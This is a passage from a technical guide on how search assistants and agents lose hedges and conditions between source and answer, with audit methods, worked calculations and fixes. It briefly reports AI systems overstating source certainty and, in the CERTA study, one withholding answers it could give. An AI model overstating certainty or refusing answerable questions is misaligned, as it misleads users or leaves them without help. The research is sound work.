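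Weekly figures will fluctuate. At a true error rate of 2%, a simple random sample of 200 answers has four errors on average, but about one week in 50 will have nine or more by chance. Nine is a sensible threshold for investigating, while an alarm at six would go off so often that people would learn to ignore it.

The judge's error rates also need monitoring. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that those rates stay the same. New subjects or a new writing style could change them, so people should label a fresh sample in each language the product supports, both regularly and after every model update. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that judges developed in English don't reliably carry over to languages that are very different from English or have little training data.

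The invented pages remain useful after release because their correct answers don't change. If the live rate rises but the scores on these pages stay the same, the likely cause is a change in the questions or the search results. If both get worse after an update, the model or its prompt is the first thing to examine.

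## Finding the stage and the cause of the loss

An audit can show that a system drops the hedges from 35% of hedged claims, but that figure doesn't show what to fix. If the answering model received "could" and left it out, a better prompt might help. If an earlier step removed the "could", changing the answering prompt won't reliably restore it.

### Saving the text after each step

To find the step responsible, a developer can save the text that each one produces. Suppose the Velorin page has a section headed "Projections from 40 patients", which contains the sentence "Velorin could cut relapses by a third if the early signal holds." An assistant that searches several times and keeps notes might leave this trail:

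| Step | Saved text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Velorin could cut relapses by a third if the early signal holds. | The heading is gone |
| Search snippet | Velorin could cut relapses by a third | The "if" clause is gone |
| Condensing | Velorin is projected to cut relapses by a third. | "Could" became the firmer "is projected to" |
| Agent's notes | Velorin cuts relapses by a third. | The last sign of doubt is gone |
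| Final answer | Velorin cuts relapses by a third. | Nothing |

The answering model copied its notes exactly, so comparing the answer with the notes would reveal no error. The loss occurred in the four steps before the model answered.

The trail shows where each marker disappeared, but not whether restoring it would have changed the answer. To test this, the developer reruns the system with the same question and saved search results, but replaces one step's output with the full original passage, including its heading, and lets the later steps run as usual. If replacing the snippet with the passage brings the condition back into the answer, the snippet caused the loss. If the condition is still missing, a later step would have dropped it anyway. The answering step needs a different test, because its output is the final answer and can't be replaced with a passage. The developer gives the answering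 model only the question and the original passage, and if a marker is still missing, the answering step drops it by itself. The developer runs each version several times because a model's wording varies.

A full passage is also longer than a snippet or a note, so a change in the answer might come from the extra text rather than the marker. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) includes a useful control. Several models each held part of the evidence for a decision and sent messages to one another. Accuracy was 35 to 51 points lower when the receiver got the sender's sentence instead of the original evidence sentence. With a plain paraphrase of the evidence, accuracy was at most 2 points lower, so rewording alone did little harm. Some of the senders' sentences had added a verdict or reversed a hazard. The experiment measured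 accuracy, not the loss of hedges, but a developer can make the same comparison between the original, a careful paraphrase and what the system wrote.

For the answering step, it also helps to know whether the flat claim came from the page. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question in three ways: from the retrieved text only, from the text plus their own knowledge, and with no text. They split medical questions into about 11,000 smaller ones and classed 28.4% of the results as "evidence overridden", meaning that a model had relevant text but relied on what it had learned in training. Retrieval found nothing relevant in only 7.0%. The three models were small and are now old, and the study looked at facts rather than hedges, but its method is easy to apply to hedges. If an assistant still answers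 "by a third" without the page, the flat claim may come from its training.

Developers can partly automate the search for the faulty step. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests four systems that store notes between conversations. One of its test facts is that a man called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. When asked whether he would draw one after meditating, a system that stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would wrongly say yes. An LLM judge checks, in order, whether the notes contain any trace of the fact, whether they include its condition, whether the system retrieved the note, and whether the answering model used it correctly. The judge attributes the error to the first step that fails its check. Its choice of category matched human labels 98.4% of the time. However, if a system garbles a fact and then stores nothing, the judge can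 only record that the fact is missing.

People outside the company can't see these intermediate texts, but they can turn off search, paste the original passage into the assistant and ask the same question. If the assistant keeps the hedge without search but loses it with search, the loss probably happens before the answering step.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit tracks 100 hedged claims through a system with three steps (splitting, condensing and answering), and every claim appears in the answers in some form, so omissions don't affect the counts. The marker is still present in 95 claims after splitting, 76 after condensing and 53 in the answers.

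| Step | Markers received | Markers kept | Share kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 100 | 95 | 95% | 5 |
| Condensing | 95 | 76 | 80% | 19 |
| Answering | 76 | 53 | 70% | 23 |

To estimate the effect of a repair, set that step's share to 100% and leave the others alone.

| Step repaired | Calculation | Markers in the answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 56 | 3 |
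| Condensing | 95 × 0.70 | 66 | 13 |
| Answering | 76 | 76 | 23 |

Repairing the answering step helps most. A repaired condensing step would pass on 19 more markers, but the answering step would then lose about six of them. The gains from repairing each step alone add up to 39 markers, while repairing all three would save 47, because each repair saves more markers once the others are in place.

The calculation assumes that the answering step would keep restored markers as often as it keeps the others. This may be wrong, because markers that were easy to lose in condensing may be easy to lose again. If the answering step dropped all 19 restored markers, repairing the condensing step would gain nothing. If it kept them all, the total would be 72. Completely repairing the answering step would give a higher total in either case, at 76.

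The ranking depends much more on the assumption that a repair prevents all the loss at its step. A developer can skip condensing by passing on the original text, which makes the input longer, but cannot skip answering. A repair to the answering step would have to save about 58% of the 23 markers lost there to match the 13 gained by skipping condensing. When Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of claims at the wrong level fell by about a third at best. A similar improvement here would save about eight markers, so skipping condensing could well be the better first change.

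The calculation also assumes that a lost marker never comes back and that the longer original text doesn't make the answering model worse at keeping hedges. With a sample of only 100 claims, the 95% intervals for the share of markers kept are 71–87% for the condensing step and 59–79% for the answering step. These overlap, so the answering step may not lose a larger share than the condensing step. Rerunning the system without condensing tests most of these assumptions. If the answers then contain about 66 markers, the calculation was sound. If they contain 55, the answering step is dropping most of the markers that the repair restored.

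### What happens in the middle steps

Most studies compare a source with a final text, but a few have examined the intermediate text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared full transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health with summaries, passages chosen by a retrieval system, and "screened" versions containing only the health-related sentences, which a model selected and copied word for word. The summaries and retrieved passages had fewer hedges per word than the full transcripts. The screened versions did not differ significantly from the full transcripts in this respect.

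The summaries lost conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I feel that", but formal ones such as "probably" and "not necessarily" became more frequent, and words expressing certainty became rarer. Some of the lost hedges may have been ordinary hesitation in speech. Wake and colleagues counted hedges per word and did not match them to claims, so we can't tell from their figures how many hedged claims were restated without a hedge.

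Screening can leave the rate of hedging unchanged and still remove most of the hedged claims. In eight videos that one of the researchers checked by hand, the screening model picked out only 192 of 845 relevant sentences, or 23%. This is another reason to count retained claims and retained markers separately at every step, not only in the final answer.

Wake and colleagues also had a model judge whether each video was reliable. The model wrongly accepted one of the 64 misleading videos when it had the full transcript, 9 with screening, 14 with retrieval and 32 with summaries. They do not think changes in certainty alone explain the differences, since the summaries had also lost emotional and personal language and gained institutional and technical terms.

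Some search agents condense every result before reading it. In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this and used it in a setting that favours clear, short summaries. Their agents had 35% less text to process and answered more questions correctly. But the researchers scored answers by exact match with a reference answer, so if the reference was "by a third", that answer would get full marks whether or not the page had said "could".

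### Agents' notes

A long-running agent eventually fills its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Many systems then replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called context compaction. The agent continues from the summary, so if the summary omits a hedge, the agent's later work will lack it too unless the agent rereads the source page.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three and interrupted them partway through. Twelve recent models each summarised the agent's history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent then continued from each summary. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The researchers used a language model to label errors in the summaries from failed runs, and checked a sample by hand. The label "premature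 commitment", meaning that the summary presents an unresolved hypothesis as settled, applied to 57% of the runs that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of steps. The researchers give no figure for successful runs, so these percentages don't show how much this error contributed to failure.

One of their cases is close to a controlled experiment on certainty. The task was to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the interruption, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which came from such a merger in 1991. But Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. All twelve models summarised the same search result:

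| Summariser | How it presented Emmanuel College | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | "Answer Identified" | Gave a wrong answer after two steps |
| Kimi K3 | A match, with a note that the name is Hebrew | Searched for longer, then gave a wrong answer |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One lead among several | Found the right school |

The history was identical in each case, so the difference in certainty must have come from the summarising step. Claude Opus 5's summary also kept other candidates open. The agent reached the right answer from that summary, but only by finding a web page that reproduced the question. Every summary also described the town as a gold-rush town, a condition that was not in the question and that the agent had introduced in its own searches.

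Notes also mix what a source established with what the model inferred. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction, and 21 of them require decisions or next steps, which a page or tool may never have supplied. They then examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, using a model to check entries against the agent's earlier results. The model found no source for 67.7% of the to-do items, compared with 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers, such as names and numbers. Both figures are upper limits, because the model tended to miss real sources.

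Once the original text is gone, the agent cannot tell the two kinds of entry apart. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the agent failed by carrying out a particular entry. One user had asked it to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The note said only to send the list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. The note had lost a condition, as in the Velorin example, but here the loss led to a wrong action instead of a wrong sentence.

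Sometimes the format of the notes causes the loss. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviews one person and answers another person's questions from structured notes. The notes did not adequately separate stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims, so the system presented all of them with equal confidence. Replacing the answering model would not have solved this. The loss may also depend on what an agent can look up again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents' summaries kept what the agents could re-read from disk but dropped some of the rules they had no way to re-read.

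### Repeated rewriting

Measurements so far suggest that rewrites don't all remove the same share of hedges, so a long chain of steps may do less damage than a constant rate of loss would imply. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times and compared each version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. On scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off.

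Even in the radiology result, fewer sentences were inflated than a constant rate would produce. If each round had inflated 20% of the sentences that were still intact, 67% would have been inflated after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵). The sentences left intact after the first round were evidently harder to distort, or some of the inflated ones later regained a hedge. Multiplying the loss from one step by five is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the loss over five steps.

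In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on "the important parts" of a text 100 times. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived, but hedges had a half-life of one retelling. This figure is rough because the article had only two hedges. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader brought back almost nothing.

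In their other experiment on certainty, they wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, which scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps of retelling, all ten scored close to 4.4. The tentative texts had become firmer, but the most assertive ones had weakened by more. At least with this model and prompt, repeated retelling seems to push text towards a moderate level of assertiveness, and not always towards certainty.

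A "may" in the final answer does not necessarily come from the page. A model might drop the source's hedge in its notes and later add one by default. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of the one before and can only discard more information, so a hedge that reappears after being dropped is a guess. Testing the model on two versions of a page that differ only in whether the claim is hedged (a minimal pair) can expose this, because the model will add the same "may" to the version that states the claim firmly.

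Loss at each step isn't inevitable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model told to pass information on faithfully did not accumulate errors over a chain of messages, but a weaker model did. When the researchers inserted a wrong value into the weaker model's chains, it was still there three steps later in 83–100% of them. They tested factual details, not hedges, but the result is a reason not to use a small, cheap model for the middle steps and then judge the system by its answering model.

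### Does the model notice the hedge?

Du and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash can recognise uncertainty but drops the markers because it gives them less priority than brevity and fluency. In their recognition test, it named the right level of uncertainty for 78.4% of the snippets, but when it summarised or rewrote whole documents, it kept the right level for only 39–46% of the findings it retained.

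The gap is large, but part of it probably comes from how it was measured. The recognition prompt pointed the model to one claim, while the scoring of the rewrites may have missed reworded hedges. The number of claims doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. When Du and colleagues showed the model up to five claims at once, it still labelled 80–82% of them correctly, although it put all five in the right order of certainty only 48% of the time.

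A developer can run a fairer test on the worked example by asking the same model, for each of the 23 markers lost in the answering step, how certain the claim is according to the passage. If the model gets 18 right, a failure to recognise hedges can explain at most about five of the losses, because the model left out the other 18 hedges even though it could recognise them when asked.

### Explanations for the habit

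Shortening the text can't be the whole cause of the loss, since models in Belem and colleagues' tests also made claims sound more certain when the length hardly changed. Short summaries can also be faithful. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were shorter, relative to their sources, than those of five recent models, yet readers rated the human ones as more faithful, though the study did not include a separate score for hedges. A developer can test the effect of shortening by raising the word limit for the condensing step and counting how many hedges, conditions and markers of hypothetical framing return.

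Models may have learned from news stories to state findings firmly. Claude and Gemini used journalistic phrasing in their news rewrites, which fits this explanation, and gpt-5.4-nano, which mostly kept the source's phrasing, distorted certainty less. Du and colleagues similarly suggest that models have learned from texts whose writers removed hedges for simplicity. News style can't explain the changes in plain paraphrases, though, and the models changed certainty more often than the journalists did. None of these studies traced the habit to particular training texts, so the explanation is plausible but unproved.

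**Prior belief.** A model might strengthen claims it already accepts and weaken those it doubts. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported each scientific finding, and how confidently, then compared the replies with the changes in the models' rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to be meaningful. This is good evidence against prior belief as the main cause in rewriting. The result may not hold for question answering, where Basmov and colleagues found that stored knowledge affected how models handled hypothetical sentences. A developer can test for this effect in question answering by putting the same "could" in a sentence about a well-known drug and one about an invented drug. If the model loses the hedge only for the well-known drug, prior knowledge is a likely cause.

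**Chance.** Random word choice is not to blame, because turning it off increased distortion, mostly towards greater certainty.

In **post-training**, developers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. If people prefer decisive answers, the model learns to be decisive. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that compared models before and after post-training. A preference for words that strengthen certainty emerged after training on human preferences, and both the preference data and the reward models (which predict people's preferences) penalised expressions of uncertainty.

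That is direct evidence of a bias against hedges, but it comes from question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own uncertainty. Nobody has shown that the same bias makes models delete a source's hedges. One way to test this is to give the same minimal pairs to an open-weight model before and after post-training. The earlier version may need a few worked examples in its prompt because it follows instructions poorly, so both versions should get the same examples. If only the later version dropped the hedges, post-training would be the likely cause. Versions saved partway through post-training could then show whether the problem began during instruction tuning or preference training.

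## Reducing the loss without retraining

A developer who knows where a system drops hedges can try several fixes without changing the model. The table lists them roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most. "Indirect" means that researchers have tested something related, but none of the studies described so far compared answers with and without the method.

| Method | Extra cost | Tests of its effect on certainty |
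|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A few words per request | Controlled, on rewriting |
| Changing the temperature | None | Controlled, on rewriting |
| Quoting the decisive words | A few more words per claim | Indirect |
| Labelling documents before indexing | One pass per document | Indirect |
| Passing claims on as records | One extraction per retrieved passage | Indirect |
| Checking and revising each sentence | At least one more model call per answer | Indirect |

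### Instructions

The easiest fix is to tell the model to keep the source's certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across models. For news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

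The third instruction did the most to reduce the share of paraphrases that became more certain. The first two lowered it only from 26.7% to 24.6%, and the third brought it down to 19.4%. About as many paraphrases (20.7%) were then too cautious. Balanced errors improve the average, but they don't help a user who reads only one answer about Velorin.

Some of the remaining 40% is probably harmless, because it includes slight changes and scoring errors. Belem and colleagues don't report how the instructions affected clear changes, which matter most to users.

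The instructions helped about twice as much with news rewrites as with paraphrases. Only the paraphrasing prompt forbade copying phrases from the source. That rule may not explain the difference, because news rewrites also had more distortion to remove, but a developer who finds a similar rule in a prompt should consider deleting it.

Du and colleagues added a longer block of instructions to their clinical prompts, telling models to use only the source, add no diagnoses or causes, keep the level of detail, and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. The share of retained claims at the right level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, to 62.5% at best. Because they added the instructions together, the gain can't be attributed to the one about hedges alone.

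These percentages leave out the claims that the models omitted. Multiplying them by the share of claims retained shows how many of all the original claims reached the reader at the right level, and how many arrived as definite statements:

| Model and task | Right level, plain prompt → longer prompt (%) | Made definite, plain prompt → longer prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 11 → 16 | 15 → 15 |
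| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 18 → 22 | 20 → 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 18 → 24 | 21 → 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handover | 24 → 42 | 23 → 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handover | 23 → 39 | 19 → 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handover | 24 → 33 | 20 → 17 |

The handover summaries improved a lot, partly because the models left out fewer claims. The patient versions improved much less, and Claude's contained as many definite statements as before, though some of these may be reworded negations or hedges that were misscored, as described earlier. Even so, a developer who reported only the rise in the share of retained claims at the right level of certainty would overstate the improvement in what patients read.

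Asking a model for accuracy can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two more elaborate ones. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the other told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
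|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across all the models and abstracts tested, the request to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they say this is untested. A simpler possibility is that the request didn't mention scope, so a model could treat "Velorin cuts relapses" as an accurate summary of a trial in 40 adults.

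In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) tested instructions about certainty in a RAG system called CERTA. The simplest version told the model to be honest about how certain it was of its answer. A second version also gave the model a score for how closely the retrieved text resembled the question, and described this score as the model's "overall certainty".

A test of CERTA used 30 multiple-choice questions, each with "I don't know" as an option, and paired every question with a relevant text, an incomplete one and an irrelevant one. With relevant texts, GPT-4.1 confidently answered 22 questions under an ordinary prompt and 12 under the second version of CERTA. With incomplete texts, the number of confident answers fell from 19 to 6.

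The researchers considered "I don't know" the right reply to eight of the 30 questions, such as "What is the meaning of life?", even when the model had a relevant text. But GPT-4.1 withheld 18 answers when given a relevant text, so at least ten were to other questions, most of them probably moral or leading ones. An assistant this cautious might answer "I don't know" about Velorin without mentioning the early signal.

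CERTA's scores are also poorly suited to preserving hedges because they measure only how relevant a page is to the question. A page that says "Velorin could cut relapses by a third" closely resembles a question about how much Velorin cuts relapses, so it would score high regardless of the "could", and the high score might encourage a confident answer.

The four instructions about accuracy or certainty differ in what they ask the model to preserve:

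| Study | Key wording | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" | The source's certainty, in both directions |
| Du and colleagues | "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements" | The source's certainty, in one direction |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | "do not introduce any inaccuracies" | Errors in general |
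| Di Scala and colleagues | "Be honest about your certainty of your answer" | The model's own certainty |

The first two helped, so an instruction should probably name the source's certainty, though this may not always work. In informal trials, Di Scala and colleagues told the model to convey as much certainty as the text did and saw little effect, possibly because their multiple-choice format had no option for a hedged answer.

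A search assistant also has to answer from the retrieved text rather than from what it learned in training. When Basmov and colleagues told models to ignore their own knowledge and answer only from the text, most models scored higher on negated, doubtful and hypothetical sentences. Adding "Let's think step by step" gave the best results on the 100 ordinary questions used to choose the prompts, but on those sentences it raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A developer who tests prompts only on ordinary questions could therefore choose one that does worse on hedged pages.

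A reasonable instruction for a search assistant would be: "Answer only from the sources. State each claim exactly as firmly as its source does. Keep any condition in the same sentence as the claim, and say whose claim it is. You may copy the source's own hedge." The developer can also ask for the past tense when the assistant reports results of finished studies. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this but did not test it. "Velorin cut relapses in the trial" is harder to mistake for a general claim than "Velorin cuts relapses".

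Worked examples are also easy to add to the prompt. Belem and colleagues suggest them but did not test them. At least one example should pair an unhedged source with an unhedged answer, or the model may learn to hedge every claim.

### The conflict over temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero for important summaries, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty were 9–20% more common at zero than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the extra changes were increases in certainty.

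Peters and Chin-Yee looked for missing quantities, the present tense and recommendations, while Belem and colleagues looked for changes in confidence. If a source says "Velorin cut relapses among the 40 adults in the trial," the rewrite "Velorin may cut relapses" is broader but less certain, whereas "Velorin undoubtedly cut relapses among the 40 adults in the trial" only adds certainty. A lower temperature could therefore reduce one error while increasing the other.

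The experiments also differed in that Peters and Chin-Yee summarised whole abstracts, while Belem and colleagues used newer models to rewrite single sentences. Only 400 of Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,300 abstract summaries were generated at a temperature of zero. They could set the temperature only for models they accessed through an API, which excluded ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

The way temperature works suggests how both results could be right. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability p. A temperature T changes each probability to

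p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the words)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As T falls, the likeliest word gains at the expense of the others, and at zero the model always chooses it. Suppose a model has only two ways to continue the Velorin sentence, with "could" or without it:

| Chance of "could" at T = 1 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% | 64% | 100% |

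Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely wording more often, which helps when that wording is faithful to the source and hurts otherwise. The most likely wording may have had the right scope in one experiment and been too certain in the other, but neither team tested this explanation.

Du and colleagues ran all their models at temperature zero and still found many lost hedges, so a low temperature does not eliminate the problem. A developer should leave the temperature where the product needs it, then run the same hedged and firm test pages at two temperatures and score certainty and scope separately. Ordinary users often can't change the temperature.

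### Quoting the decisive words

A developer can also make the model copy the words that determine a claim's certainty before it writes the answer. For the Velorin sentence, those words are "could" and "If the early signal holds". A simple text search can then check that both appear on the page, without a second model.

An instruction to quote the source has to specify which words to copy. In the Zogloxian test by Basmov and colleagues, models copied "women's rights" exactly but omitted the "might". "By a third" is likewise an exact quotation from the Velorin page. Du and colleagues addressed this in their recognition test by telling the model to "Quote the uncertainty signal, not the target phrase itself". They didn't test whether quoting first would improve a summary.

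This method can't recover a marker that the model never received. If the only sign of doubt was in a heading that an earlier step removed, the model will correctly report that the passage it received has no hedge. The model may also quote "could" in its working and then omit it from the answer, so the software should check the answer for a hedge as well.

A stronger version is to show the quotation to the user. The answer could be "The page says, 'If the early signal holds, Velorin could cut relapses by a third.'" The model doesn't reword the claim, so this suits cases where the exact wording matters, such as drug warnings. It works badly when an answer draws on several pages. Quoting a single word can also mislead, because "Velorin 'could' cut relapses" looks sarcastic.

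### Labelling documents before indexing

If a system loses headings and disclaimers when it splits documents, the developer can attach them to each chunk beforehand. Suppose the Velorin page has a section headed "Projections from 40 patients". Every chunk from that section would carry a short label:

*Section: Projections from 40 patients. Status: projection, not a trial result. Speaker: the page's writer.*

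Ordinary code can copy the heading, the date and any "Opinion" or "Satire" banner with little risk of error. The status line takes judgment, so a model or a person has to write it. Software that searches for hedging phrases, such as the program by Ningrum and colleagues, can reduce the work, but a person should check what it flags.

Kwon found that models are much less cautious about a claim attributed to a named speaker than about one marked "probably", so the label should also include a plain phrase such as "possible, not confirmed".

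Developers should store the label beside the original sentence, not in place of it. If the labelling model misreads a page, every later answer from that page may repeat the error, and the developer needs the original text to correct it. It is also safer to leave the label out of the text that the search step compares with the question. Otherwise a search for "projection" could return every labelled chunk in the index.

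Labelling takes little work for a company with a stable set of files, because each document needs labelling only once and the label can be reused for every later question. It is less practical for a web assistant, which retrieves unlabelled pages and would have to label them while the user waits. Labels also go out of date. Once the trial has finished, "not a trial result" may still describe the old page correctly, but the answer should rely on the new one.

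The gain from labels depends on how much the system loses in splitting. In the earlier worked example, fixing the splitting step completely would have added only three markers to the answers. Labels could help more if they also made later steps less likely to drop the hedges that survive splitting. A developer can measure the gain by running the same questions with and without labels.

### Passing claims on as records

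Some systems condense retrieved pages into notes, and the notes often drop hedges. Instead of free text, the condensing step can produce a record with fixed fields for each claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether Velorin cuts relapses by a third |
| Level | Possible |
| Condition | The early signal holds |
| Speaker | The page's writer |
| Exact words | "If the early signal holds, Velorin could cut relapses by a third." |

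The claim begins with "whether" so that it isn't a flat assertion. If the field read "Velorin cuts relapses by a third", an answering model that skipped the other fields would repeat that assertion.

With separate fields, software can easily detect an omission. If the condition field has an entry, the software can check that the answer includes a condition. If the level is "possible", it can look for "may", "could" or a similar word. A developer can also have the software insert a fixed phrase for each level, so that "possible" always becomes "may". This prevents the model from strengthening the wording, but it makes the answers sound repetitive.

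The model that fills in the fields will make mistakes, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Du and colleagues' recognition test. When Gemini labelled two to five snippets at once, its F1 score rose from 72.2 to 82.7 for "probable" and from 67.0 to 76.2 for "possible", perhaps because it could compare the snippets, but its scores for "indeterminate" and "non-asserted" fell by three to five points. A system that mostly handles "probable" and "possible" claims might therefore do better with small batches.

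Because the levels are sometimes wrong, the record should also include the exact words, and the answering model should follow those words if they conflict with the level. Records also work poorly for some pages, such as those that compare three explanations. These are hard to divide into separate claims, so the model may need the whole passage.

A structured format alone does not make a model more careful. Basmov and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a common format for structured data, on their 100 ordinary questions. Unlike step-by-step prompting, this did not consistently improve on the plain instruction to use only the text. Structured records may still help by carrying the hedge and the condition from one step to the next, where software can check them.

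### Checking and revising each sentence

The most expensive option is a second pass over the finished answer. For each factual sentence, the system would:

1. Find the original passage behind it (not the agent's notes), including any heading that qualifies it.
2. Ask a model whether the passage states the claim as firmly, under the same condition and as the same person's view.
3. If it doesn't, have the model rewrite only that sentence, with the passage in front of it.
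4. Check the new sentence in the same way.

The two-step prompting by Basmov and colleagues is early evidence that this kind of check can help. After a model answered, they asked it whether the text contained evidence for its answer. If it answered no, they changed the original answer to "unanswerable". This gave most of the models higher scores than the instruction to use only the text had. The researchers suggest that models may be better at judging whether a text supports a claim than at answering questions about a hypothetical text.

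However, the gap between hypothetical and plain sentences remained, and the models were old. The researchers also did not test the revision in step 3, because their second step discarded answers instead of repairing them. Belem and colleagues likewise recommend comparing each rewrite with its source, but they did not test this.

A second pass helps only if it checks the right thing. Di Scala and colleagues built a third version of CERTA that answered once, measured how similar the question, text and answer were to one another, and answered again with those scores in the prompt. This version did no better than the single-pass one. The average scores were not very informative. One question with a relevant text scored 0.59, while another with an irrelevant text scored 0.47.

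A second pass can damage good sentences if the checker flags them by mistake. Suppose 35 of 100 sentences have lost their hedges, and the checker catches 90% of these but also flags 15% of the others, as in the earlier worked audit. It then flags about 32 sentences that lost their hedges and 10 good ones. If the revision repairs four in five of the first group and needlessly weakens half of the second, about 10 sentences still lack their hedges and 5 are too cautious, which is clearly better than the original 35 without hedges.

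If only two of the 100 sentences had lost their hedges, the same checker would lead to one or two repairs and weaken about seven good sentences. A second pass that improves a poor system can therefore make a good one worse. The developer can limit the damage by revising only sentences that clearly differ from the source, and by letting the model leave a flagged sentence unchanged.

Belem and colleagues mention a related option, which is to write several versions of a sentence and keep the one that best matches the source. If each of four versions had an independent 40% chance of changing the certainty, all four would change it only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). But versions from the same model tend to fail on the same claims, so the real figure could be much closer to 40%. The system also needs a checker that can recognise the best version.

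A developer can combine these methods. A sensible start is a better instruction plus a text search for the hedge and the condition, since both take little effort. Labels or records are worth adding if the loss happens before the answering step, as is a second pass if the answering model still drops hedges that were in its input. The developer should add one method at a time and rerun the audit after each, including on sources that make firm claims, because nearly all of these methods can also make a system too cautious. If the loss remains too high, the developer can also train the model itself.

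### The Velorin answer at three lengths

None of these methods requires a long answer. Suppose the page says nothing about Velorin's effect on relapses beyond "If the early signal holds, Velorin could cut relapses by a third." A user asks how much the drug cuts relapses. All three of these answers keep the hedge and the condition:

| Length | Answer |
|---|---|
| A phrase | Perhaps by a third, if an early signal holds. |
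| Two sentences | Velorin could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds. The linked page doesn't say whether it has held. |
| A short paragraph | The linked page gives no measured figure. Its writer says that Velorin, which is still in development, could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds. The page doesn't say whether the signal has held, so this is a projection and not a trial result. |

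The shortest answer omits the drug's name because the user has just typed it, and the link shows whose claim it is. The longest adds that the drug is still in development and explicitly identifies the figure as a projection. Each answer has the condition in the same sentence as the figure. If the condition came two sentences later, a voice assistant that read out only the first sentence would omit it, and a search system that later split the answer into chunks might separate it from the figure.

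## Training models to keep the source's certainty

A model that kept hedges by default would not need reminders in the prompt or a second pass over its answers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model directly to do this. Belem and colleagues list supervised rewrites, preference pairs and reinforcement learning as possible methods. Du and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on their hospital documents or rewarding a model for preserving uncertainty, but neither team trained a model. Experiments on related behaviors suggest that such training could work, but developers can't use them to predict how large the improvement would be.

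### Supervised examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives a model inputs paired with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. Here each input would be a question with its retrieved text, and each answer would keep the text's certainty, conditions and speakers. The developer could build the examples like this:

1. Collect pages and list each claim with its level of certainty, condition and speaker.
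2. Write a question about each claim, including some that presuppose the claim is true.
3. Have the model answer every question several times.
4. Edit only the words that misstate the certainty, the condition or the speaker.
5. Write a firm twin for each hedged page and a hedged twin for each firm one, and change the answers to match.
6. Have people check a sample.

Training examples made by editing the model's own answers should cause fewer side effects than newly written ones. If the examples came from another model, training would also pass on that model's style and some of its mistakes.

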